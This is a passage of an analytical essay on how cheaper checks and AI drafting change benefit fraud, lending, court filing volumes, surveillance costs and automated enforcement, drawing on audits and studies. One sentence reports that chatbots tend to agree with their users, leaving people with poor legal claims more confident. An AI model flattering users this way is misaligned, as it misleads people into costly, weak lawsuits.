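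The two states also treated a failed check differently. Andhra Pradesh paid people without a card from the paper list, so the state bore the risk of a mistake. In Jharkhand, a household without a registered ID could go home with less food. Andhra Pradesh also had new agents hand over the money, while Jharkhand left the old dealers in charge of the grain. When Jharkhand sent a shop less grain, the dealer could pass some of the cut on to customers instead of taking it all out of what he had been stealing.

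### Unemployment aid on the applicant's word

In the United States, people who lose a job normally claim unemployment insurance from their state. State staff review the application and any documents, and they can ask the former employer to confirm the claim. In March 2020, Congress extended aid to self-employed people and contractors through Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA). Most of them had no employer for the state to ask. For the first nine months, applicants certified their own work history and eligibility, and the state approved and paid the claim.

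The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, estimated in *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) that fraud across all the unemployment programs totaled $100 billion to $135 billion between April 2020 and May 2023, or 11 to 15% of the benefits paid. GAO matched a sample of payments against other federal records and used a statistical model to get the total. The Labor Department objected to the sampling and said the model probably overstates the fraud. But it didn't dispute that fraud was rampant at the start, according to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023).

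GAO also found higher fraud rates in PUA than in the other programs, but it is hard to give a single rate for PUA alone. According to DOL OIG (2023), the Labor Department's inspector general, 10.8% of PUA claims showed signs of possible fraud, such as a dead person's Social Security number or one that appeared in several states. That figure misses fraud that left no such signs. Federal News Network reported a Labor Department estimate that nearly 36% of PUA spending was improper, but that includes honest mistakes as well as theft.

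GAO's *Pandemic Unemployment Assistance*, a 2024 follow-up, describes how people took advantage of the gap. One person, unnamed in the audit, used other people's Social Security numbers to file about 250 claims in several states, and was sentenced to 75 months in prison and ordered to repay $1.6 million, or about $6,400 a claim. Dropping the paperwork saved an honest contractor an afternoon of finding old invoices, but it saved this thief the work of forging about 250 sets of them.

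States added identity checks over time. In April 2020, 35% of the states in GAO's survey verified government-issued ID, and by the following spring 85% did. The share using outside identity-checking services rose from 19% to a peak of 79%. The delay was expensive because states kept paying claims they had already approved. One state started verifying identities in August 2020 but did not go back to claims it had already accepted. It paid more than $13,000 over 65 weeks on a claim from July that had several signs of fraud. Another state turned down a claim after about a month because the applicant never finished the identity check. By then it had paid more than $9,000, partly because the rules let states pay for weeks before the application.

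In December 2020, Congress brought back a form of the old check by requiring documents that proved earlier work. This helped less than one might expect because states had few ways to confirm what a gig worker had earned. One state accepted a tax form with mismatched fonts and a Social Security number that wasn't the applicant's. Software can now produce a forged form without those flaws.

PUA also paid people whom regular unemployment insurance would have turned away. States had received 8 million first-time applications by the end of May 2020, and the average payment was $232 a week in 40 states that GAO examined. States did not have the staff to review every claim in the usual way, and old computers were already causing wrongful denials. In one state, errors from connecting PUA to a 1970s mainframe sometimes led to denials for people who qualified. GAO estimated how much went to fraud,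 but not how many families would have missed rent during a slower, more careful rollout.

States could also look for fraud without asking honest applicants for anything, by searching for repeated email addresses, bank accounts and internet addresses. One email address in the sample GAO reviewed was linked to more than 2,000 other payments. In April 2020 fewer than half of the surveyed states used this kind of data analysis in PUA, but eventually 92% did.

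### Business loans, with and without a banker

The Paycheck Protection Program lent $793 billion to businesses during the pandemic. Private lenders decided which firms to serve, but the government took the loss if a borrower defaulted. At a traditional bank, an employee typically handled the application, often for a firm the bank already knew. Online lenders, often called fintechs, processed applications largely by software. Researchers have drawn very different lessons from the program.

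In *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023) searched loan records for signs of false information: unregistered businesses, several businesses at one home address, implausibly high pay per employee, and job numbers that conflicted with what the firm had reported to another government program. The signs clustered at certain fintech lenders, and seven additional measures showed the same pattern. By 2021, suspicious lending by fintechs was four times its level at the start. McCombs School of Business' *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes* reports that 12% of all loans, worth $64 billion, had at least one of the signs, compared with 23% of fintech loans. In an earlier draft covered by Banking Dive, nine of the ten lenders with the highest rates were fintechs.

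Honest borrowers can also show these warning signs. The address test would flag two sisters who run separate businesses from their parents' house, and an honest sole trader may never have registered a company. The flagged loans were also smaller than average, making up 12% of the loans but only about 8% of the money. Very small firms are probably more likely both to look odd in the records and to have had trouble getting a bank loan.

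In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) found that Black-owned businesses got their loans mainly from automated fintech lenders, especially in areas with high racial animus. They think automation helped by making small loans worth processing, letting banks serve places where they had no branch, and taking biased people out of the decision. Erel and Liebersohn (2020), in *Does FinTech Substitute for Banks?*, also found that fintechs made a disproportionately large share of the loans in ZIP codes with fewer bank branches.

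Traditional banks lent more to Black-owned firms after automating their own loan processing. This is the best evidence that the gap did not arise simply because Black-owned firms preferred to apply online or because fintechs approved anybody, honest or not. Howell and colleagues also report that differences in application behavior, earlier banking relationships, firm performance and fraud rates cannot fully explain the pattern. Those differences may explain some of it, but a large part of the gap seems to have come from how the old process treated people.

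I see no contradiction between these findings, since a banker who looks over a file does at least two jobs.

A banker who reads a loan file can notice that a company with 40 employees has its headquarters in an apartment, and also that the owner isn't the kind of person the bank usually lends to. Software that skips the file avoids the prejudice but also misses the warnings. Signs of fraud were concentrated at certain fintechs, which suggests that the choices of individual lenders mattered more than automation itself. Kruger blames the incentives, since lenders had little reason to look for bogus borrowers when the government took the loss. An automated lender could have compared addresses and payrolls with public records, as the researchers later did, and still made small loans to firms that banks ignored.

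The two papers use different measures, so we can't judge the program by subtracting the fraud from the gain in access. Taxpayers funded both the increased lending to Black-owned firms and the money that went to people who invented businesses.

### Which error gets cheap, and who can correct it

| Case | Old check | Replacement | What became easier | Who could put an error right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
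| Indiana | Caseworker who knew the family | Scanned documents and a phone queue | Refusing people who qualified | Call center staff, if the family got through |
| Andhra Pradesh | Passbook, often in an official's hands | Fingerprint, with a paper fallback | Paying the right worker | A local agent, on the spot |
| Jharkhand | Ration card | Fingerprint, then grain supplied by the machines' records | Cutting off people without a registered ID | State officials, far from the shop |
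| Pandemic unemployment aid | Staff review and the employer's answer | The applicant's own statement | Paying thieves in bulk | State investigators, after the money had gone |
| Paycheck loans | A banker's judgment | Automated processing | Lending to small firms, real and invented | The lender, which had little reason to |

The amount of computing explains little of the difference among the five cases. Andhra Pradesh had the most elaborate technology and the fewest wrong refusals. Pandemic unemployment aid needed hardly any new technology, since Congress had dropped the questions. It mattered more which mistake the operator could make without consequence. A call center worker in Indiana could look efficient by denying a claim, and a fintech company could approve a false one without losing money.

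Some mistakes are also easier to undo than others. By May 2023, states had identified $5.3 billion in fraudulent unemployment payments and recovered $1.2 billion, about 1% of what GAO estimates was stolen. People who receive a wrong payment have a strong incentive to keep quiet, and the cost is spread over all taxpayers. Someone wrongly refused knows right away and badly wants it fixed. That should make wrong refusals easier to correct, but only if the person can find out what went wrong and reach somebody with the power to change it. Indiana's notices gave no reason, and Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent welfare recipients automated debt notices, left them to prove that the debts were wrong.

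This gives some reason to put the strictest checks where they burden honest people least. Searching for a single bank account used for hundreds of claims stops a thief, and hardly anyone else notices. Even that search will flag a few families who share an address or an account. They may go without a week's money or a year's, depending on whether an official reviews the case before the payments stop.

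## When AI writes the applications, complaints and lawsuits

Officials usually correct a mistake only when the person it hurt objects in writing. A chatbot can now write an objection, a lawsuit or a request for government records in minutes, but someone at the office that receives it still has to read it. Junk email and mass debt lawsuits went through a similar change years earlier, when software made sending them almost free.

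### Spam and debt suits

A spammer pays so little for one more message that a mailing can make money even if hardly anyone buys. In *The Economics of Spam* (2012), Justin Rao and David Reiley estimated that spam cost American businesses and consumers almost $20 billion a year. They put the worldwide revenue of spammers and the merchants they advertised at about $200 million, so other people lost about $100 for every dollar of revenue. The losses would have been higher without filters, which delete most spam before anyone sees it. A court or a benefits office usually can't filter its mail this way, because the law requires it to answer.

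Debt buyers pay a few cents on the dollar for thousands of unpaid credit card accounts and sue the account holders with nearly identical complaints. The Pew Charitable Trusts estimated in *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (2020) that US debt suits rose from under 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, when they made up one in four civil cases. Nearly all the companies had lawyers, but fewer than one in ten defendants did. Where Pew found data, more than 70% of the suits ended in a default judgment, which a court gives when the defendant doesn't respond.

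Easier filing helped the side that already had lawyers, because answering a suit was still just as hard. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* warns that AI could widen this imbalance, since a handful of companies bring most of the predatory suits and count on winning by default. A chatbot could also write a debtor's answer, but only if the debtor opens the letter and decides to contest the suit.

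### How a cheaper draft becomes another lawsuit

*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) models a person with a legal claim who can hire a lawyer, go to court alone or drop the matter. Suppose a lawyer costs $5,000 and wins half the time, while someone acting alone spends $800 worth of effort on drafting and wins one time in ten. Going alone then makes sense only for claims worth between $8,000 and $10,500. Below that range, the drafting effort is worth more than the expected award. Above it, hiring the lawyer leaves the person better off on average.

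If a chatbot cuts the drafting effort to $80, the range of claims that people bring without a lawyer widens to between $800 and $12,300. Although nobody's chance of winning has improved, people with claims of $10,500 to $12,300 drop their lawyers, and people with claims of $800 to $8,000, who used to give up, now sue.

Courts don't have less work to do on each case either, and judges can't simply skim the new filings. US federal courts must interpret filings by people without lawyers generously. In Germany, the judges' association NRV (2026) points out that courts must examine AI-written arguments carefully too, so claimants may wait longer for a decision. Senders can also add pages with almost no effort. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) reports that some submissions to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. At two minutes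 a page, reading one would take a judge more than three working weeks.

Schmitz and colleagues call the result "agentic flooding", an AI-driven surge in the number or complexity of requests that strains a public service. Limiting the number of requests doesn't limit their length, so surges in number and surges in complexity may need different remedies.

### Eighty-four surges

To find out whether flooding is already happening, Schmitz and colleagues searched 12 countries for affected services in 13 areas of government, such as benefits, tax and immigration. A language model with web search proposed 2,288 candidates and gathered evidence on most of them, and a human reviewer made the final decisions. The study included a case only if AI could plausibly have made that service easier to use, there was evidence that demand had changed, and officials or a reputable outside source had blamed AI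 for the change. Eighty-four cases in 11 jurisdictions met all three criteria.

Officials themselves pointed to AI in 69% of the cases, and only outside sources did in the rest. Courts and legal services were the largest group, at 23%, followed by complaints to regulators at 12% and benefits at 11%. Requests became longer or more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%, and both happened in half of the cases.

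"Agentic" overstates what AI did in most of these cases. In 87% of cases, a language model wrote the text, and people generally handled the rest of the process themselves. Schmitz and colleagues found no clear sign yet of agents navigating government websites on their own. They may be missing some, because officials can recognize a chatbot's prose in a long letter but not in a form with ten short boxes.

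Most senders acted in good faith. The exceptions include people in Brazil who claimed disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates, and organized campaigns that filed records requests or voter registration challenges in bulk.

The services under the greatest strain had two things in common. Each successful submission was worth money to the sender or obliged the agency to do a lot of work, and the difficulty of applying had kept numbers down, with few rules limiting how much anyone could send. In Surden's terms, that difficulty was a latent structural constraint. Examples include Dutch homeowners' objections to property valuations, small money claims in England and civil suits in South Korea. Schmitz and colleagues think tax returns could be next, although a rule of one return per person would cap the increase.

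The strain so far has been moderate, and the study can't show that AI caused it. Only 25 of the 84 cases include figures over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The search also kept only services that someone had already linked to AI, so it doesn't measure how common flooding is. Schmitz and colleagues reply that any other explanation would require officials in many countries to have independently made the same mistake. But these officials read the same news, and those in overworked offices have some reason to blame a cause outside their control.

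### Germany's social courts

Germany's social courts hear disputes over benefits, pensions and health insurance, and they charge benefit claimants nothing. Some of them blamed AI for most of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. Increases across larger areas were smaller. In North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous state, new suits rose 9.3% to 66,308, still below the 80,052 received in 2016, according to Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026). Berlin's social court took in 15.6% more cases than in 2024, the most in six years, according to Sozialgerichtsbarkeit Brandenburg (2026). Before these increases, new social court cases across Germany had fallen by 182,099 between 2010 and 2024, according to the welfare association VdK (2026).

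The numbers rose faster in 2026. Sell (2026) reports in *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* that between January and July, suits against job centers, which pay basic support to jobseekers, were up 19% on the year before. Urgent applications, which ask a court to act before the main case is decided, were up 125% and more than doubled in 12 of the 16 states.

AI isn't the only possible cause of the rise in cases. Sanktionsfrei, a group that supports claimants, told reporters that job centers had become much harsher, and people whose rent money stops have a reason to go to court whether or not they use AI. But Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026) attributes the court's jump in urgent cases in late 2025 largely to AI. In an interview with Rath, *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht* (2026), the president of the Federal Social Court warned of gridlock and complained of AI-written submissions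 that lead nowhere.

Many claimants had valid claims, though. About a third of the suits against job centers that ended in 2025 succeeded at least in part. About half of the successful objections, the step before a suit, succeeded because of the agency's own errors or omissions. Before chatbots, some people with equally good cases presumably never wrote an objection, and the agency kept the money. They also had few specialist lawyers to turn to. According to a question tabled in the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, there were 1,619 in social law, compared with 11,314 in employment law.

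### More people suing on their own in US federal courts

US federal courts record whether each party has a lawyer, which makes the change easier to measure. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) covers civil cases from 2005 on, excluding those brought by prisoners. Until 2022, about 11% of cases each year involved someone without a lawyer. The share was 14.5% in fiscal year 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of such cases reached 41,490 in 2025, up from an earlier average of 23,210. Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs without lawyers, whose number almost doubled, while the number of defendants without lawyers fell slightly.

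Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, counted only plaintiffs and compared all filings before ChatGPT's release with all filings after it. The self-represented share rose from 11.33% to 16.94%, and reached 22.3% in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. The share grew by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before the release and by about 3 points a year afterwards, with no sudden jump at the release itself, as one might expect if people took up the tool gradually.

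Filings by people with lawyers fell only slightly over the same period, so most of the new plaintiffs probably didn't replace a lawyer with a chatbot. They seem more like the people with small claims in the model, who otherwise wouldn't have sued.

Self-representation grew most where plaintiffs have to write out a story, as expected if AI works by making drafting easier. Zhang and colleagues found that the share of civil rights plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 26% to 38%, while in intellectual property it rose by half a percentage point. In appeals over Social Security benefits, where representatives work for capped fees, it fell from 6.4% to 4%. California's small claims courts had no increase. Plaintiffs there fill in a one-page form and can't bring a lawyer, so a chatbot saves them little work. This is a reason to doubt Shah and Levy's expectation that state courts will see an even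 larger surge, at least where the paperwork is already simple.

Zhang and colleagues also compared ordinary cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 districts to exclude factors that affected both groups, such as a change in how clerks record cases. By 2025, self-representation in ordinary cases had risen 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners' cases, or 5.7 after they allowed for an earlier trend.

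The text of the complaints also supports this. Shah and Levy ran an AI detector on 200 complaints from each year, including some by lawyers. It flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026.

Georgetown Law objects that such detectors are unreliable and that nobody had tested this one on legal writing. But Shah and Levy ran it on 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, when hardly anyone could have used a chatbot, and it flagged only one. False alarms are therefore unlikely to explain the rise. Missed AI text is a bigger concern, and it would make the true share higher.

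Georgetown Law's other objection, that politics and debt could explain the rise, is harder to dismiss. The largest jump came in 2025, as household debt was rising and the Trump administration dropped consumer protection cases and froze new civil rights litigation, leaving people to sue for themselves. Comparing ordinary cases with prisoners' petitions doesn't rule out these explanations, because prisoners don't usually sue over credit reports or foreclosures. Debt seems a weaker explanation than politics, since the self-represented share in Zhang and colleagues' districts stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% from 2005 to 2022, even through the 2008 recession. The pattern by type of case fits easier drafting better than it fits either alternative alone, but all three may have contributed in 2025, and no study has separated them.

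### How the cases end

Shah and Levy looked at how self-represented cases ended within 180 days of filing.

| Outcome | Before AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | about 60% | 63% |
| The parties settled | about 20% | 23% |
| The self-represented side lost | 19% | 13% |
| The self-represented side won | under 1% | under 1% |

These shares changed little, which is surprising because easier filing should attract weaker claims. Since the number of cases doubled, the number of people in every row rose. Settlements went from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900, and dismissals from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. So more people are getting something from going to court, and there are about two and a half additional dismissals for each additional settlement. The records don't include settlement amounts, and some may have been small sums paid to end a case.

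Complaints that appear to be AI-written did worse. Cohen-Sasson scored 12,842 complaints for signs such as even sentence lengths and words that chatbots overuse. Among complaints not written on a court's standard form, those with high scores cited more law. But judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others, and 47.8% ended before the defendant answered, compared with 39%. Plaintiffs with high-scoring complaints won 6.4% of the cases that reached a clear judgment, and the others won 8.4%, but this difference means little because only 47 high-scoring cases got that far.

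The score catches only obvious AI prose, so a careful person who had a chatbot check a draft may be in the comparison group. Cohen-Sasson suggests several reasons for the gap. A federal complaint survives if its facts make the claim plausible, and chatbots are better at citing statutes than at supplying the facts of a plaintiff's case. The new plaintiffs may also have weaker cases. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, so a person with a poor claim may come away more confident. The study can't separate these explanations, and they call for different remedies. A better chatbot might help plaintiffs with the facts, but it wouldn't strengthen a weak case.

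Germany has no comparable before-and-after data. Of the main proceedings that Saxony's social courts closed without a ruling in 2025, claimants withdrew 5,643, agencies conceded 1,403 and the parties settled 576, according to Medienservice Sachsen. In Detmold, claimants fully succeeded in 12.1% of their completed suits, according to the social court's *Geschäftsentwicklung des Sozialgerichts Detmold im Jahr 2025*.

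### Who waits longer

Each new case adds to the queue for everyone else, including people with stronger claims. So far, though, there is less evidence of delay than the warnings suggest. Federal cases in the US took no longer to finish than before the pandemic. In Duisburg, the average case took 13.65 months in 2025, down from 14.8. Detmold's court received 11% more filings and still ended the year with a slightly smaller backlog.

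North Rhine-Westphalia as a whole did worse. At the end of 2025 its social courts had 84,702 suits pending, about 16 months of work at that year's pace, compared with just under 15 months a year earlier. The extra filings alone don't explain the growth. Judges finished about 3,300 fewer suits than in 2024, and at the 2024 pace the backlog would have grown by fewer than 300. The state's figures leave out urgent applications, though, which courts handle first and which may be delaying ordinary suits.

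US judges are also handling more paper per case. A self-represented case generated 23.3 docket entries, such as motions, responses and orders, in its first 180 days in mid-2025, up from 16.9 before AI. Cases where both sides had lawyers went from 18.2 entries to 22.5, so lawyers are writing more too. Congress fixes the number of judges, and current guidance bars them from drafting opinions with AI. If they are closing more cases just as fast, with more paper in each, they or their staff are working longer hours or spending less time on each page. Figures on speed wouldn't show hurried reading, which would most hurt people with strong but badly written complaints.

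Cohen-Sasson argues that being heard has value even for people who lose. That is a fair point when a hearing places little burden on others, but it is harder to defend if a family without rent money has to wait behind a 4,000-page submission.

### Who pays for a fee

Governments had responded to AI in 56% of Schmitz and colleagues' cases, usually in small ways. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases, for example to detect fake medical certificates, added friction in 14, and made minor changes to the service in 13. Friction is the quickest of these to introduce. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from sending comments on an energy plan. Schmitz and colleagues expect added friction to stop most floods of submissions, but they didn't measure whether any of it had worked. They also warn that governments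 may default to it because better options take years.

Germany may be heading that way. In November 2026 the taz newspaper reported that the state justice ministers wanted action against AI-written urgent applications, possibly including a "protective fee". *Justizministerkonferenz 2026* (Schebitz, 2026) describes the idea as a contribution from the claimant. Saxony's justice minister, whose courts had received complaints of up to 300 pages, was also considering a fee for suits, according to Die Sachsen News' *Bericht* (2026).

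A flat fee screens claims by size as much as by strength. Suppose a court charges €50. A claimant with a 60% chance of recovering €70 in wrongly withheld benefits can expect €42 on average, so they don't sue. Another claimant with a 2% chance of winning €10,000 can expect €200, so they sue, even though their case is weaker. Someone who is suing because an agency stopped their payments also may not have €50.

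Fees also don't reliably stop a surge. Filing a US federal suit costs $405, yet the number of people suing without a lawyer nearly doubled. Courts waive the fee for plaintiffs who can't afford it, but the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Combined with Cohen-Sasson's filing counts, that means about three-quarters of the additional filings came from people without a waiver. AI seems to have brought in mostly people who could pay, so a fee without waivers would fall hardest on those who can't, though they contributed little to the increase.

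Requiring people to come in person would stop AI agents, but it would also stop many of the people who had trouble with the paperwork, such as those who are ill or can't take a morning off. When US Social Security offices closed, disability applications fell, and most of the missing applications would have succeeded.

In the Netherlands, firms had been objecting to property valuations on homeowners' behalf and collecting fees for it. The government's narrower reform stopped them from collecting fees on certain types of request, but homeowners could still object for themselves.

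For a company that sues in bulk, a filing fee is an ordinary business expense, and in many US courts the winner can add it to the judgment. A debtor who never answers the suit then pays the fee on top of the debt.

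## The cost of watching people and enforcing rules

A police force has to pay someone to follow a suspect, and a city that bans daytime lawn watering has to pay someone to drive around looking for running sprinklers. Because this labor is expensive, police follow few people for long, and most minor offenses go unpunished. GPS trackers, cameras and smart meters have removed much of this labor since the 1990s, and AI is now taking over the review of the data they collect.

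### What it costs to follow a car

*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimated the cost of several ways to track a suspect. An FBI agent of average experience cost the government $130,962 a year in salary, benefits and extra pay for long hours, or about $50 an hour over 2,600 working hours.

A suspect can easily spot or lose a single agent, so teams put people on every route the suspect might take. Five agents in five cars cost $275 an hour, of which only $25 is for running the cars. With a radio beeper hidden on the suspect's car, two agents in one car can follow the signal from a few miles away. Two agents need an hour to install a GPS tracker and another hour to remove it, which costs $200 plus a $40 monthly fee, and nobody has to be on duty in between.

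| Method | One day | 28 days | Per hour over 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five agents in five cars | $6,600 | $184,800 | $275 |
| Two agents in one car with a beeper | $2,720 | $70,760 | $105 |
| GPS tracker | $240 | $240 | $0.36 |
| Location data from the cheapest phone company | $30 | $30 | $0.04 |

The saving from GPS tracking grows with time, because agents are paid by the hour. Soltani's *The Cost of Surveillance* describes GPS as 28 times cheaper than officers, which is right for a single day. Over 28 days (672 hours), it is 770 times cheaper. Soltani traces the project to a congressional hearing at which a representative asked how GPS tracking differs from following someone down the street. One difference is that police can afford to track many more people with GPS.

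These figures leave out the cost of equipment and of studying the results. A list of places where a car stopped takes little time to read, but a hidden microphone can produce 672 hours of sound in the same four weeks. Paying an agent $50 an hour to listen to it all once would cost $33,600. Part of the old friction therefore remained after recording became cheap, until software could do the listening.

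### The tenfold rule

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to search someone. In two cases about beepers in the 1980s, the Supreme Court held that people can't reasonably expect privacy in their movements on public roads. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracked the car for 28 days. All nine justices agreed that this was a search, the majority because officers had physically attached the device to his property.

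Five justices also thought that tracking someone for that long violated a reasonable expectation of privacy, whether or not anyone touched the car. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical." He joked that the same surveillance in the eighteenth century would have required a very tiny constable to hide in the suspect's coach for weeks. He was sure that four weeks was too long but didn't say how long would be acceptable.

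Bankston and Soltani proposed that judges find a violation of a reasonable expectation of privacy when a new surveillance technique costs a tenth as much as the old one, or less. They compare each technique with the previous generation of technology rather than with the policing methods of 1791. Tracking someone with a beeper costs a bit less than half as much as following them with five cars, so it passes. GPS costs about 1/300 as much as a beeper, so it fails. They admit that a factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary, but judges can check prices more easily than they can check what people expect. Orin Kerr, a law professor, had objected that few people know how common any kind of surveillance is, which makes their expectations a poor guide.

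The test matches the Court's rulings partly because Bankston and Soltani designed it around them, so the match is weak evidence that it would work elsewhere. The test also misses gradual change. If the price of tracking falls fivefold three times, the price ends up 125 times lower, but no single drop is tenfold. The Stingray, a device that imitates a phone tower to locate nearby phones, passes the test because two agents still have to drive it around at $105 an hour.

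The Supreme Court refused in one of the beeper cases to treat police efficiency as unconstitutional in itself. Bankston and Soltani reply that they object only to radical increases in police power without new legal limits. After *Jones*, according to a news report they cite, the FBI replaced GPS trackers in many cases with teams of six to eight agents, so tracking those suspects again took the labor that GPS had saved.

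### Watching a whole country by hand

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, tried to monitor the entire population using employees and informers. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) reports that in the 1980s it had around 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 unofficial informers, together about one in 75 people. A later count put the number of informers at 189,000 in 1989, according to DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008). Informers kept their ordinary jobs and met an officer in secret to report on friends, neighbors and colleagues. People under suspicion could lose a promotion or a university place, and their relatives often got into trouble too.

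Even this many people didn't cover the country evenly. Active informers made up between 0.12% and 1.03% of a county's residents, partly because the Stasi's district offices chose their own methods and some were more zealous than others. Apart from this, the districts had almost no independent power, and the regime had drawn their borders hurriedly and unsystematically. Lichter and colleagues could therefore compare similar counties on either side of a district border. They classified people by where they lived just before the Berlin Wall fell and followed them even if they later moved.

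Lichter and colleagues looked at the effect of one standard deviation more informers, an increase equal to a bit more than a third of the average. People from counties with that many more informers earned €84 less a month after reunification, spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed, and were less likely to start a business. They also trusted strangers less, by 0.1 standard deviations, a small effect that still appeared in surveys from 2003 and 2008, long after the Stasi had gone. Part of the harm might come from other things officials did in the more zealous districts. Lichter and colleagues think this is unlikely, because district officials mostly carried out orders from Berlin.

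### Databases and cameras in China

China began building a cheaper system, the Golden Shield Project, around 2000. Its first phase connected national population databases to ID scanners in hotels, internet cafés, stations and airports. The police also keep a list of people they consider a threat to stability. Local police don't have to follow people on the list who have petitioned against local officials, because the system notifies the police when one of these people buys a ticket to Beijing. The police then send officers to stop the trip.

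Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that digital surveillance changes how a dictatorship spends money. A government that can't tell committed opponents from mildly dissatisfied people has to keep the whole public content, for example with welfare and farm support. If it can identify the opponents, arresting them is cheaper. Xu tested this argument by comparing Chinese counties that got the surveillance technology early with counties that got it later.

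Counties that had finished the first phase spent 11.6% more on public security than expected based on the other counties, or 3.6% more under a more cautious model. Their spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly. The second phase added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. Arrests of political activists in those counties rose by 0.1 per county per year, from an average of 0.13.

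That is about 66 more arrests a year across all the pilot counties, a small number for China, and it covers only recorded cases. Other explanations are less likely because the two groups of counties had followed the same trend before the cameras arrived. By 2017 the gap had closed. Xu suggests that local governments may have already arrested most dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide, but the data can't show which.

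Police spending rose even though surveillance became easier. Some of the extra money may have gone into the technology, but officers also had more to do once they knew whom to look for. The same could happen wherever staff have been too busy to follow up on their suspicions.

Digital surveillance may damage trust between people less than informers did. *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (Xu, 2020) describes a survey experiment with over 500 students at two Chinese universities. Both kinds of surveillance made students less willing to take part in civic life, but digital surveillance was less likely to reduce their trust in one another or their support for the regime. Students in China may not feel free to answer such questions honestly, though. Cameras don't make people wonder which of their friends is reporting on them, which also removes one reason mass surveillance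 was unpopular.

### Five hundred speeding tickets in an hour

Most drivers exceed the speed limit. To find out what would happen if a computer enforced it, four academics from the US Military Academy at West Point and Samford University fitted a car with a sensor that recorded its speed during an hour-long commute. They then had 52 programmers each write software to issue mock tickets. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the task seemed simple, since a car is either over the limit or not.

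*Strict-ish liability?*, from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, describes three groups of programmers who wrote software to issue speeding tickets using data from the same drive. Some were told to follow the letter of the law and others its intent. Some programs issued no tickets, and others issued one for every reading above the limit. The law didn't say whether ten minutes of speeding was one offense or hundreds, which an officer with a radar gun never has to decide because the gun gives one reading as the car goes by. The car also went over the limit on hills when its cruise control was set exactly at the limit, so a program with no margin for error would punish careful drivers.

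Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) returned to the experiment in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, reporting that a typical driver could get more than 500 tickets in a one-hour trip. The same route never had more than two police cars on a given day, and often had none.

If the fine for speeding is $100 and the police catch one violation in 500, the expected penalty is 20 cents per violation. If a computer catches all 500 violations in one commute, the driver owes $50,000. The fine would have to fall to 20 cents to keep the expected penalty the same. Nobody chose 20 cents as the right penalty for speeding, and it may well be too low, but legislators who set a $100 fine probably expected drivers to pay it only rarely.

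Hartzog and colleagues divide enforcement into surveillance, analysis and punishment. They argue that a government that automates one of these should deliberately keep people involved in another, for example by having an officer review each violation a camera records. This would stop the 500 tickets but give up much of the saving.

### Water meters in Fresno

Fresno, California, tried automatic enforcement of its lawn-watering rules. The city allows watering on only three nights a week in summer, and five part-time inspectors used to look for violations. In summer 2016, 68% of households broke the rules at least once, but the city punished only 0.4% of violations. Smart meters in all its single-family homes already reported water use every fifteen minutes.

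*Man vs. Machine* (Browne, Gazze and colleagues, 2023) analyzes 88,904 homes randomly assigned to either the water cops or automatic meter checks for three months in 2018. A first violation brought a warning, and further months with violations brought fines of $50 and then $100, though some households faced only half or a quarter of those amounts. The meters couldn't distinguish a sprinkler from a bath, so the city counted anything above a set amount per hour as outdoor watering. The researchers randomly gave each automatically checked household an hourly limit of 300, 500 or 700 gallons.

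The share of households that the city punished rose from 0.1% to 14.3%. Violations fell by 17% and summer water use by about 3%. Larger fines made no difference to violations, which suggests that people reacted to the near certainty of getting caught. But the city collected fines in only two of the three months, and they appeared on the following month's bill, so some people may not have noticed how large the fines were.

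Complaints and disputes rose by 1,102%, and the city stopped issuing penalties for twelve days in August so that its phone staff could catch up. The shortage of staff to handle calls had already limited how many households the researchers could put under automatic enforcement. Heavy water users and wealthy people complained the most. The city then suspended fines, weakened the conservation rules and adopted new ones that in effect outlawed automatic enforcement, and the water cops went back to work.

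The old friction protected most Fresno residents from being penalized for breaking the rule, but it also let them use more water in a drought-prone state. Whether that was good depends on the rule. If three nights a week was a sensible limit, five part-time inspectors were far too few. If it was too strict, the city could keep it on the books because hardly anyone was penalized for breaking it. The complaints forced the city to choose, and it loosened the rule.

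### Robodebt

Unlike the meters in Fresno, the data behind Australia's Robodebt scheme didn't measure what the government wanted to control. Welfare recipients there report their income every two weeks, while the tax office records what they earn in a year. Until 2016, staff investigated when the two figures disagreed and could ask employers for the missing details. They handled about 20,000 cases a year. Then the welfare agency automated the comparison and the letters, and the number of cases rose to as many as 20,000 a week.

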